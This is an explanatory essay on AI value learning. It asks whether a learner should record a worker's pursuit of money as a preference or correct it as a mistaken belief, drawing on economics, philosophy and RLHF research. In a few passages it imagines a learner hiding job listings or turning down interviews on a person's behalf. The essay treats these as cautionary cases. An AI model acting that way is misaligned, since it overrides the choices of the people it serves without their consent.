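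Other researchers have focused on mistaken beliefs about how the world works. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues describe two examples in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025). In *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018), Reddy, Dragan and Levine suggested that people who seem to act badly may be acting sensibly on a wrong idea of what their actions do, and proposed an algorithm to estimate that idea. Gong and Zhang (2020) proposed a way to infer such beliefs together with goals when people state preferences. Adaptation neglect is this type of mistake because it concerns what a raise does, not what a person wants.

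### Learning the mistakes from examples

Nobody has a complete list of human errors, so Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tried to have a neural network learn them (*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, 2019). The network learned how simulated people with various biases turned their goals into moves on a grid. Because of the impossibility result, the researchers had to assume that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks. They also had to assume either that the person is nearly competent or that the learner already knows the person's goals in some of the tasks.

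The table shows how much of the available reward a planner collected by pursuing the goals each learner had inferred, averaged over 12 kinds of simulated people.

| What the learner did | Share of available reward |
|---|---|
| Assumed people are perfectly rational | 67% |
| Assumed people are rational apart from random slips | 80% |
| Learned their errors, starting from near-competence | 86% |
| Learned their errors from tasks with known goals | 90% |
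| Learned their errors with no such starting point | 3% |

The learner in the last row predicted behaviour well, but the goals it inferred were almost useless. When the simulated person was perfectly rational, it predicted 72% of their moves in new grids, compared with 64% for the learner that started from near-competence. A company could therefore have a system that predicts very well which jobs people will accept but cannot identify what people want from those jobs.

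The networks also planned less accurately. When the person was perfectly rational, a learner with an exact model of that person's planning collected 98% of the reward, while the two main networks collected 87% to 89%. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning people's errors. Better networks could reduce the loss, but they would still need the assumptions.

To use the known-goals method on Ann, a learner would need to observe choices whose goal it already knew. It might look at how well she picks holidays, which she takes purely to enjoy herself, and assume that she judges jobs equally well. But Shah and colleagues acknowledge that people probably have different biases in different tasks, so Ann could choose holidays well and still overestimate how much a raise would improve her life.

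A learner that makes wrong assumptions about people's errors can do worse than one that learns nothing from their behaviour. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people who were too optimistic, too short-sighted or biased in other ways. A learner that treated these people as rational apart from random slips sometimes did worse than one that kept its initial guess about their preferences.

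A learner with the right account of people's errors can find out more about preferences from some biased people than from rational ones. In a driving example, a rational driver behaves the same way whether or not he likes speed. A short-sighted driver starts to overtake only if he likes speed, so the learner can infer his preference from his driving. Learners that knew the type of error but not its exact size also did better than learners that assumed rationality.

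That is encouraging in Ann's case, since a learner might know that people overrate raises without knowing by how much. But if the learner subtracted five points from everyone's pull, it would be right about Ann and would wrongly cut Ben's from 6 to 1.

### Comparing short stretches of events

The way a learner asks its questions can also keep beliefs and goals apart. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, studied what a learner can infer when people compare two short sequences of events. A chess player may prefer a sequence in which she captures the queen, because she thinks the capture will help her win. A learner that looks only at the sequence itself would conclude that she values capturing queens. Marklund and Van Roy therefore give each sequence a score with two parts:

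score = value of what happens in the sequence + V(where it ends)

V is how well the person expects things to go from there. It includes her beliefs about the future, true or false, and leaves her goals in the first part. This provably works if people judge a sequence by the whole future they imagine following it, and if they think its effects eventually wear off. The second condition might not hold for someone who believes her first job will decide the rest of her life.

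The researchers tested the method on two simulated people who both wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a five-by-five grid. One wrongly believed that the robot could go through a wall and come out on the opposite side. The two made different choices, but the learner recovered the same goal from both. It needed about 15,000 comparisons between sequences of moves to bring the typical error down to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, far more than most people would agree to answer. When people's expectations about the future had a large influence on their choices, learning was faster if both sequences ended in the same place, because those expectations were then the same for both and canceled out.

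A learner could ask Ann and Ben to compare two years that end with the same job and the same savings. In one year, they work the longer week, spend the extra pay and finish two points less satisfied than in the other. Ann should prefer the year with normal hours, while Ben might prefer the year with longer hours if it includes his wedding. The description has to include how satisfied they were. If it covers only hours and pay, Ann will assume the six points she expects, and the learner will again conclude that she loves money. V absorbs her beliefs about what comes after the year, but not her beliefs about how the year itself will feel.

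### When raters have false beliefs

Mistaken beliefs can also affect the ratings that developers use to train AI systems. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers or actions, and the system learns to produce the kind they prefer. Dandekar and colleagues argue that these preferences depend partly on what raters think the system can do. For example, a rater who overestimates a self-driving car's skill may prefer a short road along a cliff, which would be the better route for a perfect driver. The car may then learn to take a road it can't handle.

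They tested this with 138 people in three equal groups. One group watched a video of a simulated car driving well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and the third saw no video. All three groups then compared clips of faster and more cautious driving. People who had seen the crash preferred caution more than those who had seen good driving, but the effect was small, and neither group differed clearly from the people who saw no video. The analysis used only answers that people were extremely confident about.

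In simulations, the trained system usually performed best when the rater had an accurate idea of its abilities, but there were exceptions. A system that made random moves 10% of the time did better with a rater who thought it made none.

False beliefs about money could affect ratings in a similar way. If a chatbot gives two answers about the job offer, Ann and Ben will both prefer the one that recommends the longer week, and the chatbot will learn to recommend it both to people like Ann and to people like Ben. Dandekar and colleagues advise developers to show raters how the system really behaves before they rate it, and warn that selected examples could manipulate the raters. Developers could likewise first show raters evidence about how much income improves people's lives. But if they left out the evidence that money helps some people more than others, they would be steering the ratings.

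### What would separate Ann from Ben?

Ann and Ben differ in what they expect from a raise, how they respond to evidence, and what they do once someone has paid for the wedding. The table also includes the worker who still takes overtime although her debt is gone. Suppose the raise has a pull of 6 for her too, with one point from the satisfaction she expects and five from habit. The longer hours subtract three points for each of them.

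| | Ann | Ben | Worker with no debt left |
|---|---|---|---|
| First response to the offer | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| Gain she or he expects | 6 points | 1 point | 1 point |
| After learning that the gain is one point | Refuses | Accepts | Accepts |
| After someone pays for what the money was for | Accepts (it was for nothing in particular) | Refuses | Accepts (the debt is already gone) |
| After a reminder to ask what the money is for | Accepts | Accepts | May refuse |

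People's stated expectations are the easiest evidence to collect, but they were unstable in the 2026 experiment, where answers given a month apart had a correlation of only 0.46. If the rest of the variation is random error, someone who gives a figure ten points above the average probably has a settled belief only about 4.6 points above it. People may also ignore the number when they choose, so even if Ann says she expects six points, a learner can't be sure that this is why she accepted.

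A learner can test that directly by observing what people choose after they see evidence, and even one choice can be informative. Under the common rule that the log odds of accepting equal the difference in value, Ann would accept the offer 12% of the time after learning the truth, and Ben 95% of the time. If the learner had thought Ann and Ben equally likely, one refusal would make the odds about 19 to 1 that this was Ann, and one acceptance would make them about 8 to 1 that it was Ben.

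Those odds assume that Ann fully believes the evidence. If she lowered her estimate only to four points, about as far as people in the 2026 experiment did, her pull would fall to 4, and she would still accept hours that cost three points and look just like Ben. To avoid this mistake, the learner should measure beliefs and choices both before and after it presents the evidence. By varying the hours, it can find the largest burden each person will accept, which equals their pull. It can then work out how much weight they give to satisfaction:

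w = change in pull ÷ change in b

If Ann's pull falls from 6 to 4 as her belief falls from 6 to 4, then w is 1 and m is 0. The learner can now predict that her pull would be 1 if she believed the truth, even though she never has. Ben's belief doesn't change, so the learner can't find his w. But it doesn't need to, because his belief was already right and his pull of 6 is what it would be with accurate information.

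The 2026 experiment was a test of this kind on groups. Their choices shifted only slightly, which suggests that the average respondent was more like Ben or the worker with no debt left than like Ann. A minority could still be like Ann, and a learner would have to find them one at a time.

A learner can't distinguish Ben from the worker with no debt left using stated beliefs or evidence about satisfaction. It needs cases where someone can still earn the extra money but no longer needs it for its original purpose. If Ben's parents pay for the wedding, his pull falls to 1 and he should refuse the longer hours. Such cases arise naturally, as when people finish paying off a mortgage or their children leave home. A learner with access to someone's accounts could see whether she cuts her hours afterwards. If she doesn't, it should ask her why before concluding that she works out of habit, because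 she may have found something new to save for.

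## Should a learner record the pursuit as a preference or correct it as an error?

Suppose a value learner has tested Ann and Ben and identified why each accepts longer hours. Ann expects the raise to add six points to her life satisfaction when it will add only one, and Ben is paying for his wedding. Ann now asks for help finding another job with higher pay and longer hours. The learner could treat her pursuit of money as a preference and find her the job, or treat it as an error and try to keep her from taking it. It already has the facts about her, so what it should do depends on what its developers built it to serve.

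### Six things a system could serve

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel distinguishes six targets that developers could give an AI system. The table applies them to Ann's request.

| Target | What the learner would do for Ann |
|---|---|
| Instructions | Find the best-paid job with a longer week, however unpleasant |
| Intentions | Find one she would recognise as what she meant, such as a job in her own line of work |
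| Revealed preferences | Keep offering her long weeks, because she has accepted them before |
| Informed preferences | Look for what she would want if she knew the facts and had thought them over |
| Interests | Steer her towards normal hours, which would leave her two points more satisfied |
| Values | Do what is morally right, which may mean considering her family and colleagues too |

A system that records Ann's pursuit of money as a preference takes her revealed preferences as its target, while one that corrects it as an error takes her interests or her informed preferences. Gabriel doubts that revealed preferences are a good target, because people can prefer things that harm themselves or others. But a system that serves interests needs an account of what makes a life go well, and people disagree about that. He concludes that developers should look for fair principles that people with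 different moral beliefs could all endorse. Such people might agree that a system shouldn't deceive Ann, but they would probably disagree about how much a point of life satisfaction is worth.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) rejects preferences as the target altogether. It argues that a system should instead meet the standards that suit its social role, and that the people it affects should agree on those standards. Most people would expect a careers adviser, but not payroll software, to warn Ann that the longer week is likely to disappoint her.

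### What Ann knows and what she doesn't

One reason to record choices as preferences is that people know things about their own lives that no observer does. Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium*, make this point about retirement savings, which rise when employers enrol workers by default. A worker might fund the extra savings by visiting her ageing parents less often. Her accounts would show how much more she had saved, but not how much the visits had been worth to her. A learner that talked Ben out of the longer hours to raise his life satisfaction would overlook the wedding in the same way.

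However, people can know what they want and still be wrong about how to get it. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) criticize correction in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, but they accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. When energy suppliers sell the same product under complicated tariffs, many customers fail to choose the cheapest, though it seems safe to assume that they would rather pay less.

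Ann is like a customer on the wrong tariff, because she wants only to be more satisfied and the longer week will make her less so. But her satisfaction is harder to check than the price of a tariff, because researchers measure satisfaction by asking people about it. Infante and colleagues warn that people's answers depend on what they are thinking about at the time, so economists can't escape the problem of shifting preferences by measuring happiness instead. Ann might rate her life higher on payday than on the evening she misses a friend's birthday. Researchers can average out some of this variation by asking many people on different days, but the learner would have to ask Ann herself many times.

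### Is there a rational self underneath?

Many behavioural economists want to satisfy the preferences that people would have if they made no mistakes. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls this preference purification. Infante and colleagues object that these economists treat each person as a perfectly rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell, although psychologists have found no such agent.

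People's choices sometimes change for no good reason. In one experiment, students who had just received a coffee mug typically wanted $7.12 to part with it, while others who were choosing between a mug and money typically valued the mug at $3.12. The difference seems irrational, but nobody can say which figure is the error.

The main example is Joe, who takes whichever of cake and fruit the cafeteria displays more prominently. Suppose Joe had perfect intelligence, memory and self-control, and knew every relevant fact, including exactly how much he would enjoy the cake and what it would do to his health. Those facts might still not settle how much health the enjoyment is worth. If they didn't, he could take whichever was at the front of the counter without making an error of reasoning.

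A worker with several aims may be in Joe's position. She thinks the raise is worth seven more hours a week when she is looking at her bank statement but not when her daughter is on her lap, and she may have all the facts both times.

Hausman replied that we can sometimes tell what Joe prefers without imagining an inner agent. For example, if Joe cares about his health and deeply regrets eating cake, he prefers fruit. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *‘On the Econ within’*, answered that Joe's regrets depend on his situation too. He regrets the cake when he looks in the mirror, but if he hadn't had enough money for cake at the cafeteria, he might have regretted having to eat fruit.

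Beck (2023) defends purification in *The Econ within or the Econ above*, arguing that it doesn't need an inner agent if it relies on structural rationality (whether a person's attitudes fit together) instead of procedural rationality (how she reasons).

The learner can correct for Ann's mistake without settling this debate. She cares only about satisfaction, so she has no other aim to weigh against it, and her mistake is about a fact. The learner only has to assume that she won't give up three points of satisfaction for a raise once she believes the raise will bring one point. The criticism of the inner agent is a stronger objection to correcting people who have several aims, as most people probably do.

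### The right to choose badly

Robert Sugden, a critic of purification, thinks economists can do without people's true preferences. In 2004 he proposed an opportunity criterion, under which economists respect people's choices whatever preferences lie behind them. By that standard, having both jobs open to her is good for Ann even if she picks the one that makes her less satisfied. Infante and colleagues add that economists needn't address their advice to a benevolent planner. If officials are citizens' agents, citizens who know that their choices shift with context may still want officials to respect those choices. Ann may likewise want a system that acts for her to respect her choices.

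People also seem to care about making the choice themselves. Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky (2024), in *Welfare and the Act of Choosing*, asked people about measures to improve their own behaviour, such as regular reminders about important decisions. Respondents expected to benefit more if taking part was voluntary. If the learner kept Ann on the shorter week without asking her, she might lose some of the benefit.

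If the act of choosing affects how people feel, their choices are an unreliable record of what is good for them. Bernheim and colleagues describe Norma, who has to divide some money between herself and a friend. She always splits it equally because she would feel guilty about keeping it all. She would be delighted if someone else gave her everything, but none of her choices can reveal this. The economists also ran an experiment in which participants divided money with a partner. They estimated that participants were better off with any given split when a computer had picked it than when they had picked it themselves. Likewise, a worker who hates turning down overtime might be relieved if her assistant did it for her.

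A job site has to put some vacancy at the top of the page, just as a cafeteria has to put some dish at the front of the counter. If people tend to take what they see first, the site influences their choices whatever order it uses, including an order learned from their past choices.

### Good by whose standard?

A system that overrides people's choices needs a theory of what is good for them. One such theory, from Kahneman's work on experienced utility, is that an outcome is as good as it feels while it lasts. Kahneman and Sugden explored this as a standard for public policy in 2005, a year after Sugden proposed the opportunity criterion.

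The choice of standard can reverse the learner's advice. A 20% raise adds about a third of a point to people's moods and about one point to their ratings of their lives. If the extra hours take away half a point on either measure, a learner that judges by mood should warn Ann off the job, while one that judges by life ratings should help her get it. Kahneman started with mood as his standard but came to think that people care more about satisfaction than about happiness. A learner that had adopted his earlier standard would have kept applying it after he lost confidence in it.

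Life satisfaction may be an incomplete measure too. Bernheim and colleagues found that other feelings helped predict people's choices, even after accounting for how happy and satisfied people expected to be. They consider it arbitrary to judge a life by whatever a person understands the word "happiness" to mean.

Supporters of correction can reply that recording also relies on a theory of the good, namely that it is good for people to get what they choose. Sugden could deny this and say that he is only taking a view on who should decide. That position is consistent, but it supports leaving the decision to Ann, and gives the learner no reason to believe that she wants long weeks or to seek more of them for her.

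### When can a learner set a choice aside?

*Beyond Revealed Preference* offers a compromise that keeps choice as the guide but doesn't treat every choice as equally good evidence. In this paper, the economists Bernheim and Rangel (2008) compare what a person chooses under different conditions, such as when she chooses or how someone describes the options. Their basic rule is roughly:

x is better than y for a person if she never chooses y when x is available

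If a person sometimes picks one option and sometimes the other, Bernheim and Rangel's rule doesn't rank them, and they accept that. But they would first exclude any choice in which she misperceived her options because she overlooked something, forgot it or wrongly predicted the consequences. American visitors to Britain, for instance, often look left before stepping into the road, although the traffic comes from the right. This doesn't mean they want to be hit by a car. Bernheim and Rangel call a choice a mistake if the person misperceived her options when she made it and her other choices contradict it.

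Ann accepts the longer week before she learns the truth about the raise and refuses it afterwards. If both choices count, the rule can't rank the two jobs for her. If the learner leaves out the choice she made on a false forecast, normal hours are better for her. Ben takes the longer week in both situations, so it is better for him whether or not the learner leaves anything out.

Nearly everyone in the 2026 survey overrated a raise, so if a false forecast is enough to make a choice suspect, a learner could discard nearly every decision about pay. Bernheim and Rangel accept that when most of someone's choices are suspect, those choices can't guide us. They suggest relying instead on what similar people with sound judgment choose, but they have in mind young children and people with dementia, not employees comparing job offers.

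Their definition of a mistake avoids most of this problem, because it also requires that the person would choose differently if they believed the truth. Someone who overrates a raise, but would still take the longer week after learning the truth, has a false belief and hasn't made a mistake in choosing. The small shifts in the 2026 experiment suggest that many people are in this position. The learner therefore can't establish that Ann has made a mistake until it has seen what she chooses when she believes the truth, or has good evidence of what she would choose.

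### Copying mistakes at scale

A system that learns from uncorrected choices can spread the errors behind them to many other people. In *Human bias in algorithm design*, Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues (2023) argue that algorithms often fail to reflect what users want because they learn from biased behaviour, not because the technology is poor.

In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2023) imagine a smart pantry that tracks what its owner eats and orders more of it. The owner can't resist Doritos, so they buy only small bags. The pantry detects that the bags run out quickly and starts ordering large ones. It predicts very well what the owner will eat, but the owner ends up eating far more Doritos than they want to. To serve the owner better, its designers would have to work backwards from the behaviour to the state of mind that produced it, which Kleinberg and Mullainathan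 call inversion.

They make the same argument about programs that learn to read X-rays by predicting radiologists' verdicts. Radiologists may make up to 25% more errors at the end of a shift than at the start, and a program that predicts their verdicts perfectly will reproduce the errors they make when tired. More data wouldn't help, because it would only teach the program to predict those errors more accurately. *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2* (Peysakhovich, 2018), a theoretical study of people who act partly on impulse, showed that a program that assumes such people are rational can infer the wrong goals and recommend changes that leave them worse off.

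Suppose a job site shows the longer week to 1,000 people like Ann because similar people accepted it before. If they all accept, each loses two points of satisfaction. The site gains 1,000 new examples of people who seem to want longer weeks, but it never records their later disappointment.

Most of this evidence concerns quick decisions, though, and people usually spend days or weeks choosing a job. Kleinberg and Mullainathan describe an audit of Facebook that suggests the difference matters. The program that ranks friends' posts learned from hurried scrolling, and it placed posts by friends of another race or religion lower, even though users said they valued those posts equally. The program that suggests new friends learned from more deliberate choices and did not show the same pattern. So a system that learns from people's job choices may pick up fewer impulsive errors than one that learns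 from their clicks. It will still pick up Ann's error, because she could think about the offer for a month and still expect six points.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan also argue that a partial correction can be useful. People tend to click on the first few search results even when better ones appear lower down. Search engines improved once their designers allowed for this, although the designers still understood little else about what users were thinking. Similarly, a job site could stop treating each accepted offer as proof that the person wanted longer hours, even if it couldn't yet tell Ann from Ben.

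### The learner that adopted the plateau

Correcting the pursuit is risky because the correction may be wrong. The best-known finding on money and well-being in 2010 was that emotional well-being stops rising at an income of about $75,000. If developers had used that finding to build a learner that protects people from overrating money, it would have counted the benefit of higher pay as zero for everyone above that income.

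According to the 2023 reanalysis, this rule would have been nearly right only for the least happy people with household incomes above $100,000. For someone at the 30th percentile of happiness, doubling a household income of $100,000 goes with a gain of about 0.8 points out of 100 in mood, but the learner would have counted no gain. Even the least happy would have lost out at lower incomes, since a rise from $75,000 to $100,000 goes with a gain of about half a point for them. The rule would have been wrong for most people for 13 years, or for 11 if its developers had acted on Killingsworth's first study in 2021.

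The developers' second mistake would have been to decide that only mood counted. Later discoveries about mood would not have revealed this mistake, but the developers could have avoided it in 2010, because the paper that reported the plateau in mood found none in people's ratings of their lives. A doubling of income goes with 3.8 more points of life satisfaction, which is several times the gain in mood that the learner missed, and the learner would have ignored it.

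Still, the learner would have been closer to the truth than Ann, because it would have undervalued her raise by one point, while she overvalued it by five.

It would have done much worse by Ben. Suppose that both of them earn more than $75,000, that the longer hours take away three points, and that people do as the learner suggests. If it records choices, it helps both of them into the longer week, so Ann loses two points and Ben gains three. If it applies the plateau, it keeps both of them out, which saves Ann her two points and costs Ben his three. Where p is the share of people who are like Ann, the average losses are:

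recording: 2 × p

correcting everyone: 3 × (1 − p)

These are equal when p is 0.6, so correcting everyone does better only if more than 60% of people are like Ann. The 2026 experiment suggests the share is much lower, although it tested only one kind of evidence on one group of people.

Better research wouldn't have helped Ben. If the developers had replaced the plateau with the accurate figure of one point, the learner would still have compared that point with the three that the hours take away and advised him to refuse. The accurate figure would have changed its advice only on offers whose hours took away less than a point.

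### From the average to one person

Ludwig and colleagues explain why a single rule fails by defining a person's error as:

error = what she chooses − what she would choose after careful thought about all the available information

Economists who rely on revealed preference assume that people make no error. Those who nudge people, for example by changing a default, assume that everyone, or at least most people, errs in the same direction. Designers of recommender systems assume that the errors cancel out among similar people. None of these assumptions fits a group in which some people, like Ann, work too much and the others, like Ben, make no error. Such a group works too much as a whole.

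A savings programme called Save More Tomorrow shows how much people can differ even when a general recommendation seems obvious. Its designers, the economists Richard Thaler and Shlomo Benartzi, thought most workers were saving too little. Of the workers who chose to talk to a financial consultant in the first trial, 28% raised their savings at once, 56% chose to wait until their next pay rise, and 16% chose not to raise them. The 16% may have been making a mistake, or they may have had debts to pay off first.

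Even the effect of a raise on satisfaction is an average. Ann may well be one of the people who value money highly, and for them a 20% raise might add about 1.5 points, going by Killingsworth's data. If so, the learner should lower her forecast from six points to 1.5 instead of one. If the hours took away 1.2 points, that half-point difference would be enough to change the learner's advice.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan suggest surveying a small number of people carefully and applying the results to others who resemble them. A job site could ask people a year after they moved to a longer work week whether they would do it again. The answers might show, for example, that parents of small children regret the move more often than other people, which would help the site decide whom to warn. But Ann and Ben could be the same age, in the same job and on the same salary, and the site couldn't tell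 from the survey which of them has a wedding to pay for.

### Correcting the record and leaving the choice

The learner has to decide what to believe about Ann and what to do for her, and the arguments for correction are stronger on the first question. A record that she wants longer weeks would be false, and she would say so herself if she knew what the raise would do. The learner should record her reason along with her choice. De Font-Reaulx argues that value learning needs a way to represent why people value an outcome as well as how much. The learner would record that Ann wants to be more satisfied and expects six points from a raise, and that Ben is saving for a wedding. If researchers later revise the one-point figure, the learner can update its advice to Ann without relearning what she wants.

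On what to do, the arguments for leaving the choice to Ann are stronger. Hausman and the philosopher Brynn Welch distinguish rational persuasion, which leaves people in control of their decisions, from exploiting flaws in their reasoning to get them to choose a particular option. Showing Ann the evidence is rational persuasion, but moving the longer week to the last page of the results, where she is unlikely to look, exploits a flaw in her reasoning, even if it is for her own good.

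Levy defends changing people's surroundings to help them reach their own ends, and he would even allow some restrictions on their choices. He sets aside ends that rest on false beliefs, because people reasonably disagree about whether autonomy requires us to respect such ends. Ann's case avoids that dispute because money is only her means to satisfaction. But Levy's argument works only if whoever changes the surroundings is right about the means. A learner built on Levy's own outdated claim about income and basic needs would have restricted people's choices for a bad reason.

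How far the learner should go in correcting someone therefore depends partly on what happens if it is wrong. If it is wrong about Ben, showing him the evidence on raises loses him a few minutes and he takes the job anyway, whereas hiding the job loses him three points and he may never find out why. When the learner ranks vacancies for people it knows nothing about, it can put jobs with both kinds of week near the top, list the pay and hours side by side, and offer the evidence to anyone who wants it.

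## Should a learner defer to what people would want on reflection?

Ann would refuse the longer week if she knew how little the raise would improve her life. A learner that defers to her informed preference acts on that refusal, even if she has never seen the evidence. It avoids treating her mistake as a wish while still relying on her judgment, rather than its own, about what makes a life good.

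The effect of deferring to what people would want on reflection depends on what reflection is allowed to change. The pull of extra income on Ann is w × b + m, where w is the weight she gives to satisfaction, b is the gain she expects, and m is her other reasons for wanting money. The most modest version of the idea replaces only b, using the gain she would really get. But thinking hard about her life may also change w and m, and the best-known versions of the idea allow for that.

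### The better-informed self

In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977), the economist John Harsanyi distinguished manifest preferences, which people's behaviour reveals, from true preferences. True preferences are those a person would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and was in a good state of mind for choosing. He wanted social policy to satisfy true preferences, except those that come from envy, malice or other hostile feelings. A wish for higher status might not count if it is really a wish to see colleagues do worse.

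In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), the philosopher Richard Brandt called a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person brings the relevant facts to mind vividly, repeatedly and at the right moments, without pressure from anyone else. He thought that early deprivation can make some desires too strong. Someone who grew up poor, for example, might keep taking overtime long after paying off her debts. Her desire for the money would fail Brandt's test if it faded each time she reminded herself that the debts were gone, but otherwise it would pass, even if it seemed odd to others.

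Peter Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986) describes Lonnie, a traveller who feels miserable in a foreign country and craves milk because it reminds him of home. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, who knows everything about Lonnie's body and circumstances and would want Lonnie to want clear fluids. Lonnie-Plus has to advise Lonnie rather than say what he would like himself, because the two may need different things. An all-knowing Ann, for example, could make a fortune on the stock market and wouldn't need either job, but she could still tell the real Ann which one to take.

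Railton thought that people can also discover what is good for them by trial and error. In his example, Lonnie happens to buy a bottle of 7-Up, feels better within hours and buys more. A raise is harder to learn from because of adaptation neglect, the tendency to overlook how much one will get used to a change.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety, took the idea furthest in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), which proposes what a superintelligent AI should do for humanity. In his simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Giving him box B goes against his request but gets him what he wants. Yudkowsky's system would go much further by working out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish to be, and then acting where those wishes agree. For example, two colleagues who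 want the same promotion have conflicting wishes, but both might wish that neither had to work late.

Yudkowsky saw that a person's extrapolated wishes could be hard to predict, contradictory, or hard to explain to her as she is now. Ann's case has none of these problems, since she would see the point as soon as someone told her about the raise. But suppose a learner predicted that after 20 years of reflection she would give up her career to keep sheep. She couldn't check that prediction, and she would have good reason to object if the learner began turning down interviews for her.

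### Nobody can live every life first

David Sobel argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that no one could know enough to compare all the lives open to her. A person can fully know what some lives are like only by living them, and some of those lives depend on not knowing about the others. His example is an Amish person who is unaware of what the rest of society offers. Someone who remembers other lives can't know how that life feels. She could perhaps live each life in turn, forget it, and recover all the memories at the end, but Sobel saw no reason to trust the judgment of someone who had been through that.

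Connie Rosati added in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) that how a life seems to someone depends on her character, and nobody can have every character at once. An adviser who somehow understood all these lives might have changed so much that Ann would have little reason to care what the adviser thought.

These objections are serious for a system that tries to work out what Ann would want if she knew everything. They matter much less for one job offer, because Ann already knows what it is like to work, commute and come home tired, and mainly lacks a fact about raises.

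Even a few facts may lead a person to different verdicts, depending on the order in which they learn them. Loewenstein and Ubel (2008), in *Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility*, describe research on materials that help patients choose a treatment. People who learn about the risks first make different choices from people who learn about the benefits first. If Ann would accept the job after reading about the hours and then the pay, but refuse it after reading about the pay and then the hours, there is no single answer to what she would want if she knew the facts. Good design can help, and Ubel's team found ways to graph risks that removed the effect of order. Where the effect remains, a learner should treat the question as open, because otherwise it could get the answer it favours by choosing what to mention last.

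Some choices also change the person who makes them. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if people can't know what it is like until they have it and if it changes what they care about most. Her main example is having a child. She argues that people can't make such choices by imagining how each outcome would feel, because they can't imagine the experience properly and don't know how their future selves would value it.

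Mathony and Messerli (2022), in *Transformative Experiences, Cognitive Modelling and Affective Forecasting*, tested part of this argument by combining studies of how well people predict their own feelings. People were bad at predicting how happy they would be after both transformative events, such as a serious illness, and ordinary ones, such as a football match, but they were no worse at it for the transformative events. This counts against the claim that transformative events are especially hard to imagine, at least where happiness is concerned.

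Deferring to what people would want on reflection doesn't solve the problem of changing values. A nurse who moves into hospital management may give up her evenings reluctantly and, five years later, care more about managing than about having her evenings free. Even if she forecast her happiness perfectly, a learner would still have to decide whether to defer to her values before the move or after it. If it can ask her only beforehand, it should at least tell her that people who make this move may come to want different things.

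### What people do when they reconsider

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) tested whether people take back choices that break rules they accept. They offered 110 people, mostly students, six rules for choosing between lotteries with prizes of up to $30. One was that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. Participants could use a rule to choose or choose themselves, and the result could affect their earnings. About 85% accepted each rule. Only about 10% accepted opposite rules, such as preferring C to A.

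Participants then chose between lotteries, and those who had accepted a rule broke it about as often as those who hadn't. The economists showed participants each conflict between a choice and a rule they had accepted, and let them change the choice, drop the rule or leave both as they were. The economists later ran a shorter version online with 500 people and a single rule. The table shows what people did about each conflict.

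| | Laboratory: sensible rules | Laboratory: opposite rules | Online: sensible rule | Online: opposite rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed their choices to fit the rule | 47% | 20% | 31% | 31% |
| Dropped the rule | 13% | 35% | 24% | 22% |
| Left the conflict | 37% | 33% | 40% | 41% |
| Made other changes | 3% | 11% | 5% | 6% |

In the laboratory, people revised sensibly when their choices conflicted with a rule. They mostly changed the choice if the rule was good and dropped the rule if it was bad. Nielsen and Rehbeck consider the revised choices a better guide to what people want, because people made them with more information.

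The online results are a warning for anyone who designs an assistant, because some people may simply go along with whatever principle is on the screen. People who had accepted the opposite rule changed their choices to fit it just as often as others did to fit the sensible one. This was the most complicated of the six rules, and many may not have understood it. People who scored below average on a test of careful thinking changed their choices to fit the sensible rule about twice as often as they dropped it (36% against 17%), while those who scored above average did both about equally often. If Ann changes her mind after an assistant shows her a conflict, she may have understood the conflict or she may be deferring to the assistant.

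People can also stick to a choice that conflicts with their own values. Loewenstein and Ubel describe a hypothetical choice between two operations for colon cancer. Each cures 80% of patients without complications. The other 20% all die with the first operation, while with the second, 16% die and 4% survive with one of four complications, such as chronic diarrhoea. More than 90% of people say they would rather have each complication than die, which should make the second operation better for them. Yet most choose the first, and repeated attempts to talk them out of it have had little success.

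What people are prompted to think about also matters. Healthy people tend to think life with a disability is much worse than disabled people report. Ubel, Loewenstein and Jepson (2005) found that having people think about the parts of life a disability leaves unchanged didn't help. But people rated life with paraplegia or an amputated leg more highly after recalling good and bad events from their own past and considering whether their feelings had grown stronger or weaker over time. Wilson and Gilbert report that an exercise similar to the first does help football fans, who predict milder feelings about a win or a loss after thinking about what else they will be doing.

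However, the same exercise did not significantly change how many years of life people would give up, or how high a risk of death they would accept, to avoid a disability. Similarly, in the 2026 experiment on raises, evidence changed people's forecasts much more than their choices.

Patients who know a condition from experience also make large sacrifices, so the explanation may not be that people hadn't absorbed what they had just learned. People with a colostomy, whose moods were similar to other people's, said on average that they would give up 18 months of their last ten years to have normal bowels again. They can't have been overlooking their own adaptation. Loewenstein and Ubel conclude that people care about what they are able to do as well as how they feel. So a learner that defers to informed preferences will sometimes help people choose less happiness, and it shouldn't assume from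 such a choice that they need the facts explained again.

### A conversation with Ann

Yudkowsky's system would have to predict what people want on reflection, but an assistant can usually ask them. For medical decisions, Loewenstein and Ubel similarly recommend giving patients thorough, convincing information about how each outcome would feel, then letting them decide by whatever standard they like.

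Suppose Ann asks an assistant to help her accept the offer of 20% more pay for 20% more hours. Before presenting any evidence, the assistant asks how much she thinks the raise will improve her life and what she wants the money for. Her answers show whether she has made a prediction that needs correcting. The second question may be enough for the worker with no debt left.

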